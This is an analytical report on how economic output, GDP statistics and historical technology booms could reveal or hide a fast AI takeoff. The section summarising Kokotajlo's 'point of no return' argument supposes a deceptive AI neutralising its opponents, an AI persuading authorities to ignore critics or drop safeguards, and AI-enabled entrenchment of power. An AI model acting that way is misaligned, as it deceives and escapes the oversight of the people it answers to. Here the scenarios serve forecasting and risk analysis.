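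In his reply, Christiano considers a case in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output is 100 and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 100, because the total then grows from 200 to 400 in a year. Four years earlier, AI output was only about 1, so the total grew from 101 to 200 over those four years, just short of doubling. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference and completes the four-year doubling, so the takeoff narrowly counts as "slow".

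The margin is thin enough that the classification depends on how fast AI output grows. If human output grows by 3% a year, takeoff counts as "fast" once AI output grows more than about 3.2-fold a year. (Christiano gives the threshold as roughly threefold and applies it to "perfect complements", which must be a slip for perfect substitutes.) When he wrote the reply, Christiano thought AI output was growing faster than that.

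But AI and people may be complements, meaning that they produce more together than the sum of what they would produce apart. A programmer with a good assistant is an everyday example. Suppose AI's own output quadruples every year and human output stays at 100. The last column adds an illustrative bonus for working together, equal to twice the square root of the product of the two outputs.

| Year | AI alone | Total if substitutes | Total if complements |
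|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 100 | 109 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 101 | 118 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 103 | 138 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 113 | 183 |
| 4 | 50 | 150 | 291 |
| 5 | 200 | 300 | 583 |

In both columns, the first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. In the four years before it, output grows by 50% if AI and people are substitutes, and by 167% if they are complements. The same AI progress gives a fast takeoff if they are substitutes and a slow one if they are complements, because complementary AI starts to raise output while it is still small. But if AI and people were useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, output would stall as soon as human work ran short.

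Christiano expects enough complementarity to slow takeoff significantly. One source of it is AI that handles short tasks well but still needs people for long ones, and Christiano gives perhaps a 30% chance that this alone would be enough. Computers and factories also take time to build, and doubling the number of researchers does not double the research. But AI may work mostly on improving AI, and progress would then speed up once AI matched the work of millions of people, long before it matched billions. Christiano first put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%, then raised it to 40–50%, with nearly all of the fast cases close to the boundary with slow takeoff. One commenter thinks complementarity is low enough to ignore, but would consider a slow takeoff likely if persuaded otherwise.

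Because so much of the probability lies near the boundary, small choices in measurement can determine whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow. Christiano concedes that takeoff will probably be fast under some measures of output and slow under others, depending largely on how much they value AI's research into AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on the historical check, goes further, arguing that output is a poor measure of takeoff.

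### Thirty per cent in a year

A simpler approach is to check whether economic growth ever reaches a single threshold. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. An economy growing at 30% doubles every 2.6 years, so it would soon complete a four-year doubling but never a one-year doubling. Growth could therefore be explosive for a decade without producing a takeoff that Christiano's test could classify.

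*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightens the definition by requiring a year's output to exceed 130% of the highest output in any previous year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cuts output from 100 to 50 and it returns to 100 a year later, the one-year doubling would meet Christiano's test but not this one, because output has only matched its old peak.

A temporary rise in growth can pass the threshold as well as a lasting one. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a one-off gain from automating nine-tenths of all tasks. Moving all existing labour and capital to the remaining tenth multiplies output by ten. If tasks are moderately complementary, an almost unlimited supply of everything automated multiplies it by ten again. Growth would average at least 30% a year if this hundredfold rise took no more than about seventeen and a half years. They regard this as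 the weakest of their three arguments for explosive growth. Nobody knows what share of tasks would remain unautomated, and if AI supplied only nine times the existing input on each task, the gain could not exceed tenfold.

The threshold does not specify what counts as a year. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet Matthew Barnett that world output will not exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak "for any single year" before 2043. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Caplan doubts that any technology can get past the bottlenecks, especially the political ones. If the bet compares calendar years, whether a standard burst in world output passes the threshold would depend on the month it began.

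| Six-month burst begins in | Growth that year | Growth the next year | Passes 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 32% | 10% | Yes |
| April | 22% | 19% | No |
| July | 12% | 30.4% | Barely |
| October | 4% | 37% | Yes |

Barnett would win if the burst began in October and lose if the same burst began in April. Growth in twelve-month totals, measured from any month over the previous twelve months, would peak at 37% whichever month the burst began.

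The bet that Moll made with the philosopher William MacAskill and others avoids this problem. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) says the fast-growth side wins if US output per person in any quarter is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure from up to a year before. On this measure, a standard burst in the US economy would produce growth of about 43% whichever month it began, if population stayed constant. Even a spike that rose from January to June and was gone by December would reach about 31% in its second quarter, while growth for the calendar year would be only 21%. The bet settles on the first official release that shows a qualifying quarter, except that results between 14.5% and 15.5% are decided by the third estimate. Later revisions don't affect the outcome.

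Caplan has another bet, with Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, that doesn't use a growth rate. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins if world output in some year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Because this rule compares levels of output, a burst that spans two calendar years still counts in full. But the upper limit doesn't measure speed. Steady growth of 7.2% a year would reach it, while one standard burst in twenty years of 2% growth would get only about halfway.

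## What GDP misses as the single headline indicator

Christiano's test, Davidson's threshold and the bets all rely on output, which is convenient because governments already publish GDP under largely shared rules and people broadly agree on what it means. But AI could change who holds power before it changes production, and GDP may miss some of the production it does change. GDP can also rise during an AI boom before anyone has made much use of the AI.

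### A point of no return before growth

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to change how AI turns out. People might lose influence gradually, so this point probably won't be a single dramatic day, and the decisive mistake might come years before the visible disaster. Kokotajlo thinks there is a good chance that all this happens before gross world product grows noticeably faster than usual.

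Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from better AI, but they may depend on different abilities, and each ability takes time to have its effect. Suppose AI that can automate much ordinary work arrives in 2030 and takes four years to affect output, while AI that can win a political struggle arrives in 2032 and takes one year to have its effect. The point of no return then comes in 2033, a year before the growth, even though the economically useful AI arrived first. Expecting the two to coincide therefore requires a reason to think that the abilities and delays would line up.

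Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the political route might be shorter. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than workers before it can replace millions of them, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant AI strategist. Accelerating the world economy also takes new products and factories, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with harmful aims might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade the authorities to ignore the few researchers who distrust it. People could also cause the problem themselves. In a cold war, for example, rival superpowers might keep their best AI off the market, so that it barely affected output.

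Kokotajlo would therefore define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return. A takeoff is slower the more small failures people can learn from, the more varied the AI systems are, the more worried people are, the more widely progress is spread among developers, and the stranger the world has already become. Two scenarios show how this definition can lead to a different conclusion than Christiano's.

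In one scenario, companies need years to deploy new technology widely enough to affect output, but a deceptive AI can neutralise its opponents much sooner. Takeoff is slow in Kokotajlo's sense, because weaker AI has already made fortunes and alarmed everyone. The point of no return still passes before growth picks up. Growth in gross world product then leaps from 3% to 300% a year, so takeoff is fast under Christiano's test, which counts takeoff as slow only if output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. In the other scenario, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opposition but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. Output growth therefore meets Christiano's test for slow takeoff, although people had little time to react.

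Kokotajlo also points to a historical parallel, in which many of the peoples conquered by Europeans passed the point of no return long before world growth accelerated. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world growth did not pick up much until around 1850.

DeLong's estimates weaken the parallel a little. They show world output growing about 0.27% a year from 1500 to 1700, compared with 0.10% over the previous five centuries, so growth was already rising during the conquests. But they also show growth of 0.23% a year in the ninth century, so someone who had only the output figures in 1600 would have had little reason to think anything new was happening. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, since it isn't clear what in that history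 would correspond to people losing control of AI.

One argument for using gross world product (GWP) is that it is concrete and easy to measure, and every other indicator is also an imperfect guide to the point of no return. Kokotajlo prefers a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong thing, and expects that people can find better proxies. A vague definition may be enough for a forecaster, but a government that wants to tie a decision to a measurement can't easily use a criterion like "the world has become strange".

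Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that growth would speed up only after AI had automated an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that AI that capable might also be able to cause a point of no return. AI could still become conspicuous in particular industries or companies before then, and Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy than GWP.

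Kokotajlo doesn't claim to know the order of events, and says the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. His argument does show that normal growth is weak evidence that nothing important is happening, though a sustained jump in output would still be strong evidence of an important change. GDP is also still a sensible measure for other purposes, such as estimating how much a country can consume or tax.

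### Falling prices and rising quality

AI production can grow enormously with little effect on GDP, because prices fall almost as fast as output rises. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate US spending on AI computing from the electricity that data centres use, the chips inside them and the cost of renting those chips, then adjust for quality.

| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
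|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing capacity, in Nvidia H100 chips or equivalent | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| Quality-adjusted AI output (2023 = 1) | 1 | 24 | 567 |

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a word. At a fixed level of performance, the price of a token fell by about 97% a year, or 35-fold. Answers also got 2.2 times longer each year, so the cost of a comparable answer fell only about 16-fold. Spending on running the models grew 2.4-fold a year, so their output grew about 39-fold. Training of new models grew about ninefold a year after a similar adjustment. Combined output from running and training models grew roughly 2,300% a year.

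These figures depend on some bold assumptions. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their computing power between training and running models, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split. They also measure quality by scores on standard tests, which may be a poor guide to economic value. Someone who uses a highly capable model to tidy up an email gains little from the extra capability. The economics blog Conversable Economist similarly suggests that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond some level.

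Most AI production also isn't counted separately in GDP because it is an input to other products. If an insurer uses AI to process claims, GDP includes the insurance but doesn't count the AI a second time. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed straight into final products. They call this an upper bound and don't claim that errors in measuring AI materially affect headline GDP today.

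Even with perfect price statistics, a 10,000-fold improvement in making one product could raise GDP only a little more than a tenfold improvement. In an imaginary economy with 100 hours of work available, a translation and a haircut each take one hour, and people want exactly one translation with every haircut, so the economy produces 50 of each. If AI cuts the time for a translation to a tenth of an hour, the economy produces 91 of each, a rise of 82%. If AI cuts it to a ten-thousandth of an hour, the economy produces almost exactly 100 of each, a rise of 100%. Haircuts then take up nearly all the work and nearly all the spending.

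The result would be different if people always spent half their money on translations. They would buy 10 or 10,000 times as many translations and the same number of haircuts as before. The table shows how much output would rise when measured with the type of index that BEA uses.

| Translations become | If people want equal numbers | If half of spending always goes on translations |
|---|---|---|
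| 10 times cheaper | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 10,000 times cheaper | 2-fold | 100-fold |

The output figures in the middle column are correct, because people have only about twice as much, but they are almost identical for two very different technologies. The figures in the last column are correct only if statisticians notice that translations have become cheaper. If they record no change in price, they will record no growth, because spending hasn't changed.

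GDP can miss improvements in quality when a product's price doesn't change. Brookings' *Counting AI*, a proposal for better US statistics, gives the example of a software company that adds AI features to a product and keeps the price the same. Statistical agencies are also cautious about adjusting for quality. Korinek and McKelvey note that a fall of 20–30% a year in quality-adjusted prices counts as an outlier even in fast-moving technologies. They estimate that the quality-adjusted price of running AI models falls by 94% a year.

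AI now competes mainly with slightly older AI, and this competition drives its price down. Korinek and McKelvey suggest that if AI becomes a close substitute for workers, its price will depend more on wages and may stop falling so fast. Rapid growth in what AI can produce would then start to appear in GDP, perhaps abruptly. A central bank relying on GDP would date the burst of growth from that point, even though AI production had been growing explosively for years.

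### Investment that nobody counts

New technology can make a company look less productive while it is learning to use it. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one chair a year. It takes ten of them off production for a year to build a new ordering system, which then lets the firm make two more chairs a year than before. Output goes from 100 chairs to 90, then to 102. Measured productivity falls by 10%, rises by 13%, and then stops growing. But the firm was never less productive, because in the year it made only 90 chairs, it also built a system worth the ten chairs those employees would have made.

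Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. Firms that adopt a major technology also have to retrain staff and redesign how they work, and national accounts mostly leave out the value of what this effort creates. Measured TFP growth is too low while firms are building up these hidden assets and too high once the assets start to pay off. On a graph, the error in productivity dips and then rises, like a letter J. In simplified form:

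understatement of TFP growth = hidden investment per dollar of visible investment × visible investment's share of output × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Suppose companies spend 2% of national output on AI equipment and, for every dollar of it, make another $2 of hidden investment that official statistics don't count. If measured investment grows by 30% a year and the capital stock by 5%, official TFP growth is 2 × 0.02 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point, too low. If measured investment later shrinks by 5% a year while the capital stock still grows by 5%, official TFP growth is 0.4 percentage points too high. Once measured investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even if the hidden investment continues.

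Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden part from share prices, since investors will pay for a well-organised company even though its organisation isn't on the balance sheet. Earlier research found that each dollar of computer equipment was associated with about $12 of market value, give or take $4. Research spending causes almost no error because it has grown steadily for decades, but software causes a large one. In the version published in 2021, they put US TFP at 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Official figures therefore understated TFP growth by about 0.3 points a year between those dates. An error of that size is far too small to hide the standard burst, but it is nearly half of the yearly gain that Aghion and Bunel expect from AI.

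Using share prices to estimate hidden assets could overstate them in a stock market boom, when investors' excitement pushes prices up. The J-curve is also hard to test with productivity figures alone, because the theory predicts weak growth in the early years, and growth would also be weak if AI weren't very useful. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* puts TFP growth, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, at only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, which fits either explanation.

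The initial dip has sometimes lasted for decades. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* gives a delay of nearly 50 years for steam, longer than for electricity. If firms adopted AI within months instead, the dip could be short and deep enough to be mistaken for an ordinary recession. Official figures would then show the fastest growth after firms had finished reorganising, and anyone using those figures to date the transition would date it too late.

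### Growth from the building boom

In late 2026, news reports gave contradictory accounts of AI's effect on US growth. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) described AI spending as a significant boost in the third quarter, when investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annualised 37.4%. *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (Kommersant, 2026), a Russian newspaper article, cited an estimate that imports of AI equipment had reduced growth by about 1.5 percentage points in the same quarter.

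Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports. If an American company buys $100 million of foreign chips, investment and imports each rise by $100 million, and GDP stays the same. The subtraction removes foreign production that was counted in investment; it doesn't mean that the chips harmed the economy. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that the contributions of AI-related investment and AI-related imports roughly cancelled out in the third quarter.

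Ignoring imports can make the AI investment boom look far more important to GDP growth than it is. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports the economist Jason Furman's calculation that the US economy barely grew in early 2025 if data centres and information technology are excluded. But if companies had not made these investments, they would not have imported the equipment for them either, so GDP would have fallen by much less than the full amount invested.

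Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, gives a more complete estimate, using the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about 2.5% of GDP, 1.3 points above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went abroad, including nearly 90% of the spending on computers but only about 10% of that on construction. The quarter that stayed in the US equals about 0.3% of GDP, which is also roughly how much the boom had raised GDP in the full simulation. Adding the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend, brings the effect to 0.6%. The extra spending began in mid-2024, so even the larger figure amounts to less than 0.3 points of growth a year.

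Furman describes this as the result of just one model. The model also leaves out any productivity gains from AI, which Furman thinks are beginning to appear but calls "debatable and not large". If the building boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth in the model would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after. AI might have been equally useful throughout, but someone who followed only GDP might conclude that it had started to make the economy more productive and then stopped.

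Spending on data centres has only a small effect on American GDP, partly because GDP excludes imports. In gross world product (GWP), one country's imports cancel out another's exports, so all of the spending counts. A rise in GWP could therefore overstate how much people benefit from AI even more than a rise in US GDP would.

### What better accounts could repair

The confusion over the building boom is the easiest to clear up, because statisticians already publish investment and imports by category. Rapidly changing prices and hidden investment are harder. One proposal is a satellite account, a separate set of figures for one part of the economy, compiled using GDP methods. BEA already has such accounts for the marine economy, which made up 1.8% of US GDP in 2022, and the digital economy, which made up 10%.

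Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, explain how BEA could build a separate account for AI. Its economists would choose the relevant products, estimate how much of each is AI, and then calculate the output, jobs and pay involved. BEA's tables are detailed enough to have three categories for woodworking saw blades, but they have none for AI alone. They group AI chips with other chips and AI software with other software. BEA could use company reports or buy private data to separate them, since new government surveys would take many years, according to Highfill and colleagues.

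Korinek and McKelvey have already made a rough account of AI production by imagining that all the data centres and AI laboratories are on an island, which imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. In 2025 the island produced $110 billion of training and $164 billion of services, and its imports cost $23 billion. Its GDP was therefore $251 billion, similar to the revenue of US airlines. After adjusting for quality, they find that its GDP grew by more than 2,600% that year. Such an account would show a surge in AI production that had not yet affected the rest of the economy, but it would not show whether the surge would ever be useful to anyone.

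For faster results, Brookings suggests an index of AI use. AI companies already count the tokens their models process, and they could report totals by industry and region without identifying customers. A sudden rise in law firms' use of AI, for instance, might be an early sign of changes in legal jobs. The index would need adjustment for the length of answers. If answers became 2.2 times as long each year, the token count would more than double even if people asked the same questions.

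Statisticians could also count more of the hidden investment. They made a similar change when they began to treat research spending as investment, but Korinek and McKelvey point out that this came decades after it was first proposed. Reorganising a company is even harder to value than research, because nobody buys or sells the result separately.

Better national accounts would do little about the order of events that worries Kokotajlo. If an AI system persuaded officials to drop a safeguard, or a government secretly used one to entrench itself, there might be no change in production to record. Better accounts also wouldn't remove the ambiguity in the economy of haircuts and translations. Its output at most doubles however good the AI becomes, so anyone who wants to know whether translations are 10 or 10,000 times cheaper has to measure translation prices directly.

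## How official statistics registered past technology booms

Economists have estimated in retrospect how much steam, electricity and computers each added to growth, and when. Comparing those estimates with the figures available during each boom gives an idea of how much anyone could have known at the time.

### Steam, electricity and computers in hindsight

The estimates come from growth accounting. A new technology raises labour productivity directly in two ways: workers get more of the new equipment, and the industry that makes it becomes more efficient.

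contribution = equipment's share of national income × growth of equipment per worker + industry's share of output × TFP growth in that industry

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates that steam added 0.38 percentage points a year to British growth from 1850 to 1870. Railway profits made up 2.1% of national income and railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year, which gives 0.021 × 5.9 = 0.12 points. Railways produced 4% of total output and their total factor productivity grew by 3.5% a year, which gives another 0.04 × 3.5 = 0.14 points. Steam engines in mines and factories added the remaining 0.12 points.

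*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) makes a similar calculation for electricity in the United States. The figures for computers, which include software and telecoms equipment, come from the Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel.

| Technology | Possible starting dates | Contribution before the peak (points a year) | Peak window | Contribution at the peak |
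|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | 0.01–0.02 until 1830, then 0.20 | 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| Electricity, US | First commercial power stations, about 1882 | About 0.35 in 1899–1919 | 1919–29 | About 1.0 |
| Computers, US | First commercial computers, about 1951; microprocessor, 1971 | 0.68 in 1974–90, 0.87 in 1991–95 | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam was slow to affect the economy because for a long time it saved little money. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire cotton mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and by 1830 steam had only just caught up with water as a source of power in Britain. The cost fell to £8 by 1870, once engineers had learned to build reliable high-pressure boilers. Crafts cites an estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if James Watt had never improved the steam engine.

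The economic historian Paul David found that electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. In the 1920s many factories gave each machine its own electric motor, which let them improve their layout and save on buildings and equipment. TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% in 1919–29. David and Gavin Wright found that productivity growth sped up more in industries that adopted the new motors more widely. Their results imply that the motors added 2.4 points a year to manufacturing's TFP growth. Manufacturing made up roughly 30% of the economy, so this comes to about 0.7 points a year for the whole economy.

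Electricity's peak depends entirely on that estimate. Without it, electricity contributed only about 0.3 points a year in the 1920s, no more than before. The figures for steam and computers leave out indirect gains of this kind, because nobody had measured them convincingly.

Computers added more to annual growth in 1974–90 than steam did in any period, yet the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Crafts thinks the puzzle is why people expected so much from computers so soon. The comparison slightly overstates computers' lead over steam, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Removing the adjustment would lower computers' contribution by a little under 0.2 percentage points. Other economists, using a broader measure of income, put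 that contribution at 1.07 points a year in 1995–98, well below Oliner and Sichel's figure for the late 1990s.

These numbers don't measure how much slower growth would have been without the technology. If there had been no railways to invest in, some of the money would have gone into canals or other useful projects.

### How the choice of dates changes the verdict

Steam raised British labour productivity by about 1% in total between 1760 and 1830, then by about 12% over the next forty years. A study that stopped in 1830 would have found almost no economic effect. Averaged over the full period from 1760 to 1910, steam's contribution was 0.14 percentage points a year, well under half its peak rate.

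The length of the delay also depends on which dates are chosen. Crafts's working paper puts the lag between Watt's engine and its main effect at about 80 years, but the published version, Crafts (2004), *Steam as a general purpose technology*, puts it at about a hundred. Either number is defensible, because the peak window began 81 years after Watt's patent and ended 101 years after it. Computers took 45 years to reach their peak, counting from the first commercial machines, but only 25 counting from the microprocessor. Crafts (2021), *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that the lag was substantial for steam and electricity but not for computers. Three cases with movable starting dates can't establish that delays are getting shorter or that AI's will be shorter still.

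A badly chosen end date can create an apparent slowdown. British TFP appears to have grown by 0.75% a year from 1873 to 1899 and by only 0.05% a year from 1899 to 1913. Some historians blamed a late Victorian slowdown on the exhaustion of steam's potential. But those averages depend heavily on their first and last years. When Crafts and two colleagues analysed the whole series, they found at most a slight weakening of the trend. Steam's contribution to TFP growth fell by only about 0.1 percentage points after 1870, too little to explain a collapse.

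Historians also revised their estimates of productivity growth during the Industrial Revolution about a century and a half after the fact. An influential estimate from 1981 showed TFP growth surging to 1.3% a year in 1800–1830. Crafts's later estimate for 1780–1831 is 0.3%, which no longer shows a surge.

This record is also too coarse to reveal a short burst. The estimates of steam power in British industry use data from only a few years, such as 1800, 1830 and 1870. Nearly all of the roughly 7.6% that steam added in 1850–70 could have come in a single year, although nothing suggests that it did.

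### The American speed-up of the 1990s as it happened

US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and economists now link much of the change to computers. The pickup mattered to the Federal Reserve because an economy with faster productivity growth can expand more quickly without causing inflation. But the Fed could not see it in the official figures at first. In January 1995 they showed that output per hour had grown by 2.2% in 1994. A year later, around the time BEA changed how it added up the output of different products, the figure for 1994 was down to 0.5%.

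Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, thought the improvement in productivity should have been visible and blamed the statistics. Jacobs and van Norden (2010), in *Lessons from the Latest Data on U.S. Productivity*, quote him telling colleagues in December 1995 that "the data are lousy". In March 1997 he said the productivity numbers were very rough because output and labour came from separate sets of data.

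Greenspan was right to suspect that productivity grew faster in 1996 than the official statistics showed. The first figure for that year was 0.7%, which suggested that productivity growth was slowing. The government raised it to 1.3% a year later and to 2.5% a year after that, so the published figures didn't show strong growth for 1996 until 1999.

Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, reconstructed the productivity figures as they stood each January (real-time data) and compared them with the long-run forecasts made at the time. The table includes the average forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the forecast from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). All figures are annual growth in labour productivity, in per cent.

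| Start of | Previous year's growth, as first reported | The same year's growth, as reported in 2004 | Long-run forecast, survey | Long-run forecast, CBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 1997 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1998 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1999 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 2001 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 2002 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
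| 2003 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2004 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

(Fourth-quarter data weren't available in January, so Edge and colleagues assumed that the pace of the first three quarters had continued.)

Forecasters barely changed their estimates of trend productivity growth until 1999, then raised them abruptly in 2000. Individual economists' estimates followed a similar path. In 1997 Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1% a year, in line with the average of the previous 23 years. Robert Gordon estimated 1.85% in 1999, 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

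Part of the jump in 2000 came from a change of definition. In late 1999 BEA began to count software as investment, along with other changes in method, and this raised measured GDP growth for past years. Forecasters in the survey said that the revision had raised their long-run estimates by about 0.2 points on average, out of a total rise of 0.7. The new methods made the speed-up look smaller, because they added 0.4 points a year to growth in the slower years of 1987–94 but only 0.2 points in 1995–98.

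Forecasters were also late to notice when the boom faded. The CBO was most optimistic in early 2001, just after a first report of 4.4% growth for 2000 that officials later cut to 2.8%. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, estimate that trend productivity growth peaked around 2000 and fell to about 1% by 2022. By that estimate, the trend had been falling for several years in 2004, when the average forecast in the survey was still rising. Others might date the turning point later. Aghion and Bunel, for example, treat 1996 to 2007 as one wave in their historical averages.

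### How forecasters changed their minds

Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule reproduces the forecasts well. Each year, take the difference between the latest growth figure and the old estimate of the trend, and move the estimate by a fixed fraction of it:

new trend = old trend + 0.115 × (latest growth − old trend)

If the old estimate is 2% and productivity grows by 3%, the new estimate is 2.115%. One good year changes the estimate very little because most good years are followed by ordinary ones. With the data available at the time, the rule gives 1.0% at the start of 1997, 1.4% in 1999, 1.9% in 2000 and 2.2% in 2001. The estimate also dips in 1997 and 2002, as the survey did.

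The fraction 0.115 comes from earlier statistical work on how much the trend moves compared with temporary fluctuations. It is the best choice if the trend typically shifts in a year by about an eighth as much as growth fluctuates around it. If growth rises to a new rate and stays exactly there, the rule takes nearly six years to register half of the rise and about nineteen to register 90%. A higher fraction would be quicker, but when Edge and colleagues tried 0.219, the estimates fluctuated more than the actual forecasts did. The right value is quite uncertain. One of the studies they cite could not rule out zero, which would mean never updating the estimate.

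The slowdown of the 1970s produced the same pattern in reverse. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimated trend growth at 2.8% in 1970. It lowered this to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Edge and colleagues conclude that economists took about five years to recognize how large the slowdown was. In the 1990s, most of the adjustment also took about five years, starting from the middle of the decade.

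Bad data only partly explain the delay. When Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the revised figures of 2004, the estimate no longer dipped in 1997, when it was 1.7% instead of 1.0%. But it still didn't reach 2.0% until 2001. With better figures, forecasters would not have thought that productivity was slowing, but they would not have recognised the new trend much sooner.

Slow recognition of a change in productivity growth can also affect the economy itself. Edge and colleagues put a lasting one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth into a standard economic model and ran it twice. In the first run, everyone recognises the change at once. People expect to be much richer later, so they want to spend more now and will save only if interest rates are higher. At those rates, the economy has more machines and buildings than firms need, so investment and employment fall sharply despite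 the faster productivity growth.

In the second run, people use the updating rule. They mistake the first few years of fast growth for temporary good luck, so interest rates rise only gradually and the high productivity makes it worthwhile to hire and invest. This produces a long boom that looks much more like the late 1990s. In this model, investment booms when people don't yet believe that growth has permanently increased, which is a reason for caution about treating heavy investment as proof that companies have understood a change that the statistics didn't capture. The result depends on everyone learning at the same pace as professional forecasters. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that people may know more about their own prospects than about the national trend, but point out that everyone's wages and returns depend partly on that trend.

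### Why the first figures are unreliable

Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours worked. *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?* (Jacobs and van Norden, 2016) gives as its first explanation that output and hours usually rise and fall together, so productivity growth varies less than output growth. An error of a given size therefore matters more for productivity growth. If output grows by 3% and hours by 1.5%, productivity grows by 1.5%. If statisticians later revise output growth down to 2.5%, output growth falls by a sixth but productivity growth falls by a third.

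The second explanation is that corrections to output and hours are less closely correlated than output and hours themselves. Productivity would stay the same if statisticians always revised both by the same percentage, but in practice much of the correction to output carries over to productivity.

The earlier paper by Jacobs and van Norden measures the size of revisions using figures published between 1968 and 2010. Annual productivity growth outside farming averaged 2.0%. For 80% of the years, the total revision was between −1.2 and +1.8 percentage points, a range wider than average growth. For growth averaged over five years, the corresponding range was about −0.2 to +0.8 points a year. A longer window reduces the revisions, but it also reduces the differences in growth between periods, so the five-year revisions were almost as large relative to those differences as the yearly ones.

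Quarterly figures are less reliable. In *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?*, Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024) at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the figures, examined every quarter from 2000 to 2015. The first estimate of annualized growth, published within 40 days of the end of the quarter, was revised up or down by 1.6 percentage points on average over the next five years, while average growth was only about 2%. Later revisions were usually negligible.

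The first estimates explained 46% of the variation in the revised figures published five years later. This rose to 60% after two scheduled revisions in the months following the first estimates. These early revisions replace guesses with real data, while later ones mostly reflect new sources, methods and definitions. The direction of the early revisions did not help predict the later ones. A range around the first estimate had to be 7.1 points wide to have a 90% chance of containing the figure published five years later. The largest downward revisions were for quarters in the 2008–09 recession, when people particularly needed to know what was happening.

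None of these revisions corrects for the hidden investment behind the productivity J-curve.

Even perfect data would leave a larger problem, according to Goto and colleagues. A single strong year could be a fluke or the start of a new trend, and measuring that year more accurately doesn't settle which. If uncertainty about the trend in a given year is 100 before any data for that year arrive, it falls to about 67 once every release and revision for the year is available, and to about 26 with the growth figures of many later years as well. Most of the reduction comes from the later years.

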